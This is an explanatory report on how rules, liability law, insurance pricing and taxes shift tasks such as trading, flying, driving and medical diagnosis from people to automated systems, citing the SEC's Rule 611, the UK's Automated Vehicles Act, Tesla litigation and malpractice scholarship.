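Faster computers, pricing in single cents and payments to traders who posted quotations also favoured electronic markets. The New York exchange responded by opening its displayed prices to fully automatic trading in October 2006. The SEC calls its own new rules an important impetus for that decision. Two years later the exchange replaced its specialists. They had overseen every incoming order, run the floor's auctions and kept an orderly market in their assigned shares (SEC, 2015). Their successors still run auctions at the start and end of the day, but computers match most orders in between.

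On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule completely, as summarised in its *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026). The full proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), argues that markets are now so fast and well connected that brokers' duty to their clients is protection enough. The SEC also blames the rule for helping to increase the number of exchanges from eight in 2005 to 17 now, because traders must take account of every exchange's protected prices, however little business that exchange does. Some traders and academics want to keep the rule.

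SEC chair Paul Atkins was one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule in 2005. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that a senior official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027. Until then the rule remains in force.

Repeal would also delete the legal definition of an automated quotation, so a price offered by hand would formally regain equal standing with an automated one. Trading would still be very unlikely to return to the floor, because buyers' software would give priority to prices it can reach in a fraction of a second. One participant in an SEC discussion likened the rule to scaffolding that can now come down. The comparison is apt because the electronic market that the rule helped build no longer depends on it.

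### Evidence, notice and ways back

These rules demanded very different kinds of proof, and they differ just as much in how they treat people who can't or won't comply.

| Mandate | Evidence behind it | Notice | Exemptions | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit emergency brakes | Track tests and estimates of lives saved | Five years, perhaps seven | More time for small manufacturers; heavier vehicles not covered | The deadline can move, but cars already built keep their brakes |
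| Use automatic height-keeping | Measured errors and a numerical risk target | About 15 months in the United States | Military aircraft, with a 2,000-foot gap | Crew reports a fault and the controller restores the gap |
| Use automatic landing | Approval of aircraft, airline, crew and runway | Airlines apply when ready | Some hand-flown landings with a head-up display | Climb away, wait or divert |
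| Obey TCAS | Service experience, then a fatal collision | Short, as the equipment was already on board | Stall and ground warnings | Rules can change, but all crews must follow the same one |
| Protect only automated prices | Studies of trade prices and the difference in speed | About two years | Failures at the other market, among others | Repeal is possible, but floor trading would probably not return |

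Height-keeping was tested most strictly, because planners set an acceptable level of risk in advance and then measured whether aircraft met it. Rule 611 was debated most publicly. The SEC received more than 700 letters on its first version, rewrote the package and received more than 1,500 on the second. The TCAS rule had the most urgent reason and the least room for debate, although the near miss in Japan had exposed the same problem 17 months before it led to any deaths.

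The two autopilot rules are the easiest to reverse, since a crew can opt out mid-flight and a controller or another airport will accommodate them. Crews still have that option because pilots fly by hand elsewhere. Rule 611 offered no comparable option, because floor traders could keep quoting by hand but had much less business once customers had moved to electronic markets. A rule meant only to favour the machine may therefore end human operation more thoroughly than one that orders people to use it.

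All of these mandates automate narrow functions: holding an altitude, braking for a moment, landing on an equipped runway, commanding a climb, or filling an order at a stated price. No country appears to have a general ban on manual driving, though some philosophers have argued for one. Such a ban would be much broader than any rule in the table, and harder on people who could not comply. A pilot without a working autopilot can fly at a lower altitude, but someone who needs to get to work and can't afford an automated car has no similar alternative unless the government provides other transport.

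## How does liability move control from people to machines?

The law can discourage people from driving, or from diagnosing patients unaided, without banning either, by changing who pays or faces prosecution when something goes wrong. If the maker or an insurer is responsible for accidents while the machine is in control, people have a reason to hand over control. People who keep doing the task themselves take a legal risk if courts treat refusing a better machine as careless.

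### Britain's bargain with drivers

Britain has written the most complete law under which drivers hand over both the driving and the liability for it. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car or a whole model only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, it must be able to travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, without anyone monitoring it so as to intervene immediately. A system that needs a driver to watch it fails, however good it is. Each authorisation also specifies the locations and circumstances in which the car passes, and these form its operating domain.

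Under the Act, some authorised features will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over. Others will need nobody on board, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody.

The user-in-charge sits where they could drive but leaves the driving to the car. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. If it runs a red light or hits a cyclist, they have committed no driving offence. They keep the immunity if they take over during a problem the car caused, as long as they drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

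The immunity does not cover the person's fitness or qualifications to drive. They also remain responsible for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car, and they commit an offence if they switch the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. In court, they must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

When the car needs the user to take control, it issues a "transition demand", which sets a period for doing so. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, but does not specify a length. Suppose it is 20 seconds. If the car hits a van after 10 seconds, the user is still immune, because the car must keep driving safely until the period ends. If the user is still reading after 30 seconds and the car hits a van, the immunity has normally ended. But the car must also deal safely with a user who never responds, and if the crash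 happened because the car failed to do so, the user remains immune.

The Act therefore ends human oversight in these cars but keeps the person as a fallback. Taking over is hard for someone who has stopped paying attention, as it was for the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 when their autopilot disengaged. The government's draft safety principles leave this handover to other rules.

A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for ensuring that the car keeps passing the test. The company does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability, so if the car breaks a traffic law, there may be nobody guilty of careless driving. But regulators can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), they can also fine the company, and can prosecute it if it misleads them about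 safety.

Under section 2 of an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable for the damage when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer must pay the person behind the wheel as well as other victims, and can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer (HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018)). Victims can be paid without proving that a carmaker's software was defective. A person whose own negligence in letting the car drive itself was the sole cause of the crash gets nothing for their own injuries, but the insurer still pays everyone else (Johnson's *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2023)).

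Driving by hand remains legal, but these two laws give a motorist good reason to leave the system on. A motorist who drifts into another car while driving by hand may be prosecuted, and ordinary third-party insurance will not pay for their own injuries. If the system is driving when this happens, the motorist has committed no offence and the insurer compensates both drivers.

### A law waiting for its first car

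No British motorist can claim the new immunity yet. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that cars should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for a machine, while companies objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

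The government aims to bring the whole Act into effect by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*. The first substantial part to take effect, a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services, opened on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a car to British customers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026)).

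London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 under ordinary private-hire licences rather than the new permits. Under those licences, a driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible even while the software drives, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. At that point, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. A permit there also requires the consent of Transport for London, which had not said when it would publish its guidance, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

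### Mercedes, Tesla and a camera for eyes

Companies can offer a similar bargain without a new law. Mercedes-Benz has said it will take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system causes when customers use it properly. The driver may look away, but must take over within ten seconds when asked. In the United States, Mercedes limited the system to about 40 mph on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, so it accepted liability mainly for driving in slow traffic, where severe crashes are rare.

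The offer seems to have attracted few buyers. In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Drivers may place little value on freedom from blame that applies only in traffic jams.

The same bargain matters more in medicine when it lets a clinic do something it otherwise could not. Digital Diagnostics, an American company, sells software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking each result. The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnoses, so a family doctor who cannot interpret a photograph of a retina can offer the test without being responsible for the diagnosis.

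Tesla's Autopilot left the driver responsible for supervising the car at all times. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), Tesla argued that the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator, was solely to blame. A federal jury in Miami held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

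A company that fears such a verdict could have its system do all the driving, as Mercedes did in slow traffic. But it could also monitor drivers' attention more strictly, or stop the system from working on unsuitable roads. Those changes would strengthen human oversight or extend manual driving, so making the manufacturer pay doesn't always shift control to the machine.

The victims' lawyers also argued that Tesla had oversold what Autopilot could do. "Autopilot" is not among the words Britain will restrict, but a separate offence will cover marketing likely to make people believe a car can safely drive itself when no regulator has approved it to do so.

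### When refusing a machine becomes careless

Negligence law can also put pressure on people who never agreed to hand over control. Suppose a precaution costs *B*, the harm it would prevent has a probability *P*, and that harm would cause a loss *L*. Under the Hand formula, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The American judge Learned Hand set this out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand thought the owner should have taken the precaution of keeping someone on board during working hours.

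The same formula can require a machine and later make the person beside it unnecessary. Suppose that a harmful missed diagnosis costs a patient $200,000 on average. The other figures here are also invented:

| Precaution | Cost per scan | Harmful misses prevented | Expected benefit per scan | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add software to a radiologist | $5 | 1 in 5,000 | $40 | Yes |
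| Keep a radiologist alongside early software | $30 | 1 in 4,000 | $50 | Yes |
| Keep a radiologist alongside better software | $30 | 1 in 20,000 | $10 | No |

The radiologist in the last row is as skilled and as expensive as before, but has fewer errors to catch because the software is better. If the radiologist also changes some correct readings to wrong ones, the benefit of having a radiologist is even smaller and could be negative.

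This reasoning may still apply to a professional whose colleagues do without the machine too. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Hand held that this was no defence, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The sets were cheap, and some owners thought them necessary.

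The radio gave the tug's captain information, but he still decided what to do. The case is therefore good authority for a duty to consult a useful machine, but weaker authority for a duty to follow its recommendations.

### Judging people by the machine's standard

The law professor Ryan Abbott goes further in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), proposing two changes that would apply once a machine is safer than a reasonable person. American law can hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective product, even if it took reasonable care. Abbott's first change would instead judge the machine's conduct by the ordinary rules of negligence, as if a person had acted, to give companies more reason to develop safer machines. The second would judge people by what the machine would have done.

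Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car going 30 mph. An alert driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers about 20 metres before braking, and hits the child at about 24 mph. An automated car that reacts in half a second stops in just under 20 metres. Under current law, the driver was probably not negligent, since no reasonable person could have stopped in time. Under Abbott's standard, the driver would be liable because the machine would have stopped.

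It seems unfair to blame motorists for having human reflexes. Abbott's proposal makes more sense if the fault is the earlier decision to drive by hand, which they could have made differently. But that reasoning applies only to motorists who had a real choice. The Hand formula can account for this because the burden *B* includes the price of an automated car, whereas a standard based only on the machine's performance would treat rich and poor motorists alike.

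People could still drive under Abbott's rule, but they or their insurers would have to pay for every injury a machine would have avoided, and premiums would presumably rise to match.

### How doctors could lose the last word

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predict that American malpractice law will produce a similar result in medicine without anyone proposing it. Their argument concerns diagnosis by specialists who work away from the patient, such as radiologists.

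Liability begins to move control to machines when software is demonstrably more accurate than doctors. Courts have traditionally protected doctors who followed their profession's customs, but by 2009 almost half of the American states had adopted a general test of reasonable care. In those states, a doctor who ignores a better and affordable diagnostic tool will risk liability, much like the tug owner without a radio. In states that still defer to custom, the pressure comes later, once most specialists use the software. Hospitals can also buy this software as an online service, so the cost of equipment is a weaker excuse than it was for earlier inventions.

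At first, the standard of care will probably be a doctor working with the software, because each catches errors that the other misses. This costs the hospital more than before, because it pays for both. If the software improves until it does as well alone as with a doctor, using it alone will satisfy the standard. If a doctor then overrules the software and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can cite the software's better record.

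The fear of being sued could discourage doctors from overriding the software even when doing so would help patients. If a doctor disagrees with the software in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, always overriding it would give 40 patients the wrong diagnosis, and each would have a strong legal case. Always deferring would give 60 patients the wrong diagnosis, but few would have a strong case because the doctor followed the accepted standard.

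Hospitals will also want to save money. Froomkin and colleagues expect them to employ fewer doctors and give each one more of the software's diagnoses to check, until the checks become cursory. The doctors remain liable for errors they have little chance of noticing, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. Eventually, the doctors refuse the work, their insurance becomes too expensive, or hospitals and insurers decide that they no longer need to check the software.

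Froomkin and colleagues accept that patients might be better off in the short run. They fear a later stage in which software learns mostly from its own diagnoses and nobody can audit them. To prevent this, they would define the standard of care as the software plus a doctor "meaningfully" involved in reviewing the diagnosis. Using the software alone would then be negligent, however accurate it was.

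Froomkin and colleagues considered milder remedies, such as excusing doctors who overrule the software unless they were grossly negligent. That would protect independent judgement, but they worry that it would encourage too many bad overrides. If doctors who don't use the software were generally exempt from liability, hospitals would still have financial reasons to replace doctors, and the exemption would remove a reason to adopt software that helps patients.

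Their own remedy gives up much of the saving from automation, and they admit that some people may be unable to afford care as a result. It may also reduce accuracy, since a person reviewing a very accurate machine's answers can introduce more errors than they correct. Today's patients could therefore pay more for worse diagnoses so that future patients have doctors who can still question the software. That trade might be fair, but it is hard to defend as the standard of care owed to a current patient. A hospital could instead preserve expertise by having doctors read a sample of scans independently, which would interfere with fewer diagnoses.

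### Is being better on average enough?

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law, AI's superior accuracy does not create a legal duty to use it. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) lets a court reject that opinion if it has no logical basis.

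In Berz's view, doctors have a duty to use an AI tool only if a device regulator has approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and enough information has been published for them to judge when it is suitable. They have a duty to follow a particular result only if they can also understand in clinical terms why the software produced it.

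One of Berz's objections to a duty to defer to AI is that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor being sued. Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment supports this objection, since such a duty would have made roughly one in five of the radiologists less accurate. Berz also warns that a system with better average results may still do worse for patients who were rare in its training data, such as members of racial minorities or people with unusual conditions.

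Berz further argues, less convincingly, that the Hand formula "stalls" on opaque software because nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case. A good trial can measure how often software and doctors miss cancer, even if nobody can explain how the software works. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the same basis. Berz replies that drugs have to meet much clearer standards of safety and effectiveness than AI does, but that is a reason to test AI better rather than to demand an explanation of every result.

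The two articles disagree more about what should trigger the change in the law than about where the law should end up. Once a tool meets Berz's conditions, doctors would ordinarily have to use it and would need a better reason than "mere unease" to refuse. NICE, a public body, could then create the duty that Froomkin and colleagues expect American courts to create. The main difference is that NICE would examine the evidence before the duty began, whereas a court examines it after somebody has been hurt.

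### What mock jurors do

Experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence on whether overriding a machine is legally dangerous. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice.

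When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than those who did not. When it recommended an unusual dose, participants did not clearly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose over those who accepted it, even though standard care normally protects a doctor.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). About three-quarters sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the abnormality, compared with between half and two-thirds when the AI had also missed it or there was no AI. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

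These results suggest that doctors could feel pressure to defer to a machine before it has been shown to outperform them, since disagreeing with the AI was enough to increase blame. Error rates help jurors see that the software often raises false alarms, so a radiologist may have had good reason to dismiss a warning. But reading a short account online is very different from sitting through a trial, where experts would explain the radiologist's decision and jurors would discuss it.

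Lawsuits also give a one-sided picture of overrides. When a doctor overrules the software and is right, the patient has nothing to sue about, so jurors see only the overrides that went wrong.

### Have courts moved as predicted?

Seven years after Froomkin and colleagues published their article, no American appeal court appears to have taken the main step they predicted, which was to hold a doctor negligent simply for making a diagnosis without AI. Nor does any court appear to have held a motorist negligent for driving manually when an automated car was available.

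The prediction could still be right, because its conditions have hardly been met. Software has matched or beaten specialists in some tasks, but the review of breast screening by Ciurescu and colleagues supported using software as a second reader, not as a replacement. Malpractice cases also take years, and those that settle create no precedent.

Courts seem to have taken decades to require X-rays, judging by the examples in Froomkin and colleagues, who say the requirement came soon after the technology was introduced. In 1910 a court in Washington state heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it did not treat failing to take one as clear negligence. An Oregon court accepted in 1928 that such a failure could be evidence of negligence, and the duty was firmly established by 1961. The portable defibrillator became standard equipment for emergency crews more quickly,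 about ten years after the first clinical reports. This happened after the American Heart Association endorsed it, which is closer to Berz's route than to a duty created by judges.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the same Washington court held that eye doctors should have given a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although specialists did not routinely test patients that young. No other court followed the decision directly. English judges have also questioned failures to use available tests. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the court held that a small risk of very serious harm made a doctor's decision not to refer a patient to hospital indefensible.

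According to a 1983 article on autopilot litigation quoted by Froomkin and colleagues, a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched to manual control in a crisis. But American courts have also expected crews to keep a proper lookout while the autopilot flies, so pilots can be blamed both for taking over and for failing to watch.

Once courts adopt a machine as the standard of care, they may be slow to abandon it. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, brain damage and cerebral palsy, and it came to be used in about 85 per cent of American births. Later research undermined those predictions, but juries kept finding against doctors in monitoring cases.

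## Can insurance prices or taxes end manual operation without a ban?

Liability rules determine who pays after a crash, but they affect most motorists before one, through insurance premiums. If driving by hand costs more to insure than letting a machine drive, some people will hand over control without being legally required to. A tax could add the cost of harm that insurance doesn't cover. Either way, people could still legally drive by hand if they paid more, so whether they stop would depend on how much more it costs and whether they can afford it.

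### From claims to premiums

In its simplest form, an insurance premium is

claim frequency × average claim size + the insurer's costs and profit.

Suppose 5 cars in 100 produce a claim each year, the average claim is $12,000, and the insurer needs $150 per car for its costs and profit. The premium is $600 + $150 = $750. Now suppose a driving system halves the number of claims, but its sensors make repairs more expensive, which raises the average claim by 30 per cent. The premium falls to $390 + $150 = $540, a drop of only 28 per cent.

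The best evidence on claim frequency is a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* It counted other people's liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars over 25.3 million miles in four cities. It then compared them with claims against human drivers, adjusted for the postcodes where the robotaxis worked. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had nine claims for property damage, 88 per cent fewer than human drivers, and two for bodily injury, 92 per cent fewer. Those percentages imply about 75 and 25 claims for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance in Waymo's small counts, the reductions could be 77 to 95 per cent for property damage and 71 to 99 per cent for injury.

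Insurance claims capture some crashes that police reports miss, since an injured person has a reason to claim whether or not an officer came. They also partly reflect fault, because the operator of a robotaxi hit from behind will seldom have to pay. But the human claim rate depends partly on estimates of how far insured people drive, and Waymo helped write the study. Its main results also cover only how often people claimed, and an insurer needs to know the size of the claims too.

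Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, similarly wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human ones.

When data are thin, actuaries' standard method is to take a weighted average of a group's own record and a larger pool's, giving the group's record more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applied a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities and gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. If a city has had 4 crashes per million miles and the whole fleet has had 6, the insurer would assume about 5.1 with a weight of 0.46 and about 5.8 with a weight of 0.12. A city with a good record therefore gets only part of the discount its record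 suggests, and a new city has no record at all. Software updates make pricing harder still, because last quarter's losses may be a poor guide to the next version's, as Insurance Business' *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer* points out.

### Half price, on the carmaker's figures

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade nevertheless began charging Tesla owners about 50 per cent less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is on. The offer started in Arizona and Oregon and reached Colorado in June. In October Lemonade (2026) extended it to Teslas with older hardware. The insurer connects to the car's computer to see which miles the software drove, so owners don't have to report them.

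The discount rests on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's own safety data, according to Recamara (2026) in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. Analysts quoted by Reinsurance News warn that insurers may see losses rise if they base discounts on assumed benefits instead of observed outcomes. A Belgian road-safety group also found that Tesla's software often exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal, according to Kirkham and Mannes (2026) in *Tesla's Automated Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits*.

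An earlier discount shows how this can go wrong. Fortune (2017) reported that the insurer Root was offering lower rates for Teslas with Autopilot, after the federal regulator found that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 per cent once Autopilot's steering feature became available. In 2019 the consultancy Quality Control Systems obtained the underlying data. Mileage was missing for most of the cars, and the crash rate had risen among those with complete records.

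The Lemonade discount also doesn't reward drivers for giving up control completely, because Full Self-Driving requires a person to supervise it (Carrier Management, 2026). Even if the lower rate is accurate, it reflects the combined performance of the software and an attentive owner. Waymo's claims record is better evidence about cars with nobody at the wheel, but people can't buy a Waymo for personal use.

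The saving is also smaller than it sounds. Under a pay-per-mile policy, the customer pays a base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. With a base rate of $40 a month and 6 cents a mile, 1,000 miles of manual driving would cost $100. If the software drove every mile, the bill would be $70, because the discount halves only the mileage charge. Tesla charged $99 a month for the software in early 2026, so the $30 saving would cover less than a third of its price. The discount would cover the full price only for customers whose mileage charges were at least $198 a month before the discount.

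Some Tesla owners may pay that much. Recamara cites an average Tesla premium of $4,149 a year, against $2,513 for all cars, mainly because repairs cost more. A typical Tesla owner would need 39 per cent off the whole premium to pay what the average motorist pays. Tesla's own insurer offers up to 10 per cent off to people who use the software for more than half their miles. It knows more about how Teslas crash than any rival does, but in 2025 it still spent $1.15 on claims and expenses for every dollar of premium.

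### Would insurance price human drivers off the road?

Many people predict that safe drivers will switch to automated cars, leaving a shrinking group of bad drivers whose premiums rise until they stop driving too. Whether this happens depends on which drivers switch and how traffic changes around those who keep driving.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 drivers, 80 are low-risk and cost the insurer $600 a year each, and 20 are high-risk and cost $1,600 each, for an average of $800. If 60 of the low-risk drivers switch to automated cars, the 40 who remain cost $1,100 on average, so premiums rise by more than a third. But the remaining drivers now share the road with safer cars. If that cuts their claims by 30 per cent, the average falls to $770, which is less than the original $800.

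| Situation | Drivers in the pool | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone switches | 80 low-risk, 20 high-risk | $800 |
| 60 low-risk drivers leave | 20 low-risk, 20 high-risk | $1,100 |
| Safer traffic cuts claims by 30% | 20 low-risk, 20 high-risk | $770 |

A 30 per cent fall in manual drivers' claims seems realistic once most other cars are automated. Suppose 70 per cent of a manual driver's claims involve another moving car, and 60 per cent of those other cars are automated. Waymo reports 115 injury crashes with other vehicles in the three most common categories (at junctions, side to side and front to rear), 82 per cent fewer than the 641 human drivers would have had. If manual drivers benefit equally when the other car is automated, their claims fall by 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.82, or 34 per cent. A fall of more than 27 per cent is enough to bring the average back below $800. Both this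 effect and the rise in premiums would be much smaller in the early years, when few of the other cars are automated.

The example also assumes that the insurer charges everyone in the pool the same price, that it has no overheads, and that the safest drivers leave first. Real insurers try to tell good drivers from bad ones. If they did so perfectly, a low-risk driver would keep paying $600 however many others left, and $420 once traffic was safer. High-risk drivers also have the most to save by switching. If 15 of them left instead of the 60 safe ones, the average would fall to about $660 even before traffic became safer.

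Premiums could still rise for two reasons. The first is that an insurer must spread its fixed costs over fewer customers. Fixed costs of $20,000 a year come to $200 each for 100 drivers and $500 each for 40. That alone would turn the fall in the example into a rise, from $1,000 to $1,270, though a large insurer can spread some of its costs over other business. The second is that claims could grow larger if courts began to judge motorists by what a machine would have done, as Ryan Abbott proposes.

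Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect demand for ordinary car insurance to shrink for a different reason. As liability moves to manufacturers, fewer people will need their own policy, and a large manufacturer can cover many of its own losses. Waymo, however, is buying at least some cover. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, describes a partnership that includes motor fleet and product liability insurance.

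Higher premiums may also fail to take bad drivers off the road. About one American motorist in seven drives without insurance. A person who can't afford the premium and has no other way to get to work may well do the same. That driver would pose the same risk as before but have no insurance to compensate victims.

### Regulators and minimum cover

American insurers can't always charge the premiums their models produce, because states regulate premiums and some states must approve a change before it takes effect. California also requires insurers to give most weight to a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. In 2021 Tesla was still seeking permission to use its driving scores there, and the state had approved no rate increase for private cars since April 2020, according to S&P Global (2021). Rules like these slow discounts for automated miles as well as surcharges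 for manual ones.

Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026) reports that New York's regulators rejected an application from Tesla's insurance company in 2026 because the company would have covered only Teslas. An insurer that accepts only one make of car and discounts automated miles could draw the safest customers out of the common pool, which is the first step in the example above. Eligibility rules can therefore protect manual drivers from rising prices, while making automated driving more expensive for people who would switch.

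Minimum cover requirements favour manual driving more directly. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. A Californian driving by hand needs only $30,000 of cover for each person injured and $60,000 for each crash. A serious injury can cost far more than that, and few motorists have enough savings to pay the rest. The victim, a health insurer or the taxpayer then bears a cost that the driver's premium does not include.

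### Insurers that want a person involved

Outside motoring, insurers more often favor human involvement than discourage it. In business aviation, a policy for an owner-flown jet commonly names the approved pilots and requires regular simulator training. The insurer may also require a second pilot in an aircraft that one person may legally fly. Insurers have few claims to use in pricing a small fleet, and one crash can cost millions, so they have good reason to prefer a known safeguard to a promising new one.

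Malpractice insurers set their prices mainly by specialty, location and claims history. None appears to advertise a lower rate for doctors who let software make the diagnosis. In the late 1980s, a Massachusetts malpractice insurer did offer anaesthetists about 20 per cent off if they agreed to use monitors that track a patient's oxygen and breathing, but those monitors assisted the doctor rather than replacing them. Froomkin and colleagues predict that insurers will one day be reluctant to let a doctor overrule software with a better record. That would be the first real pressure from malpractice insurers on doctors to give up control.

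Some insurers are instead refusing to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered insurers optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Interest in such exclusions was growing by July, according to the Claims Journal article *Interest in AI Exclusions Growing With Omnipresent Risk*. A business with such an exclusion may have no cover for mistakes made by software acting alone, while its employees' mistakes remain insured. It can then stay insured by keeping a person in charge, even if that person adds little to accuracy.

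Insurers add these clauses because they fear correlated failure. An insurer can predict roughly how many unrelated errors a thousand employees will make in a year, but one faulty model used by a thousand customers could produce that many claims in a week. Exclusions are a crude response because, if worded broadly, they treat a well-tested scan reader the same as an experimental chatbot.

A higher price is a milder response. PYMNTS reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine planned to sell cover for AI robots at about 20 per cent more than conventional industrial insurance. The policy also pays for replacement workers or a substitute robot when the machine breaks down, so the higher price does not show that robots are more dangerous.

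### Taxing the harm to other people

Insurance leaves other people bearing part of the cost of driving. Economists' standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others so that they take it into account when deciding how much to do. A tax like this on driving would apply to automated cars as well as human drivers. A robotaxi that injures fewer people per mile than a human driver would be taxed less per mile, and the difference would be the penalty for driving by hand.

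Even a driver who never makes a mistake raises the risk for everybody else, because a crash between two cars needs both to be there. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) compared insurance costs across American states as traffic grew denser, and estimated that one more typical driver in California raised other people's insurance costs by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year. That is 14 to 27 cents a mile for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, in 1990s prices. The effect was small in states with little traffic.

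By this reasoning, even a perfect robotaxi would owe some tax, because it gives careless drivers another car to hit. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, and other drivers probably caused many of them.

A rough estimate of the penalty on manual miles can start from the injury-crash rates given earlier, 3.77 per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. NHTSA estimated that crashes in 2019 killed 36,500 Americans, injured 4.5 million and did nearly $1.4 trillion of harm, including lost quality of life, or about $300,000 per casualty. The crash rates count every vehicle involved, so a two-car collision counts twice. If a typical injury crash involves two vehicles and one casualty, each vehicle's share of the harm is $150,000.

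| Step | Cents per manual mile |
|---|---|
| Harm avoided: 3.10 crashes per million miles × $150,000 | 46.5 |
| Half of this harm falls on people outside the car (assumed) | 23.3 |
| Deduct liability insurance: half of a $2,513 premium over 12,000 miles | −10.5 |
| Charge | 12.8 |

The result is about 13 cents a mile, or $1,530 a year for somebody who drives 12,000 miles. For a car that does 30 miles to the gallon, that equals a petrol tax of about $3.80 a gallon, compared with the federal tax of 18.4 cents. A charge of that size would influence far more people than Lemonade's discount does.

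But the figure is sensitive to its assumptions. The cost per casualty includes damage-only crashes and deaths on fast roads, so it is probably too high for city streets. Splitting each crash between two vehicles has the opposite effect, because Edlin's reasoning would charge each driver for all the harm their presence made possible. Deducting the average premium may also make the figure too low, because most people pay for insurance by the year and save almost nothing by driving one mile less.

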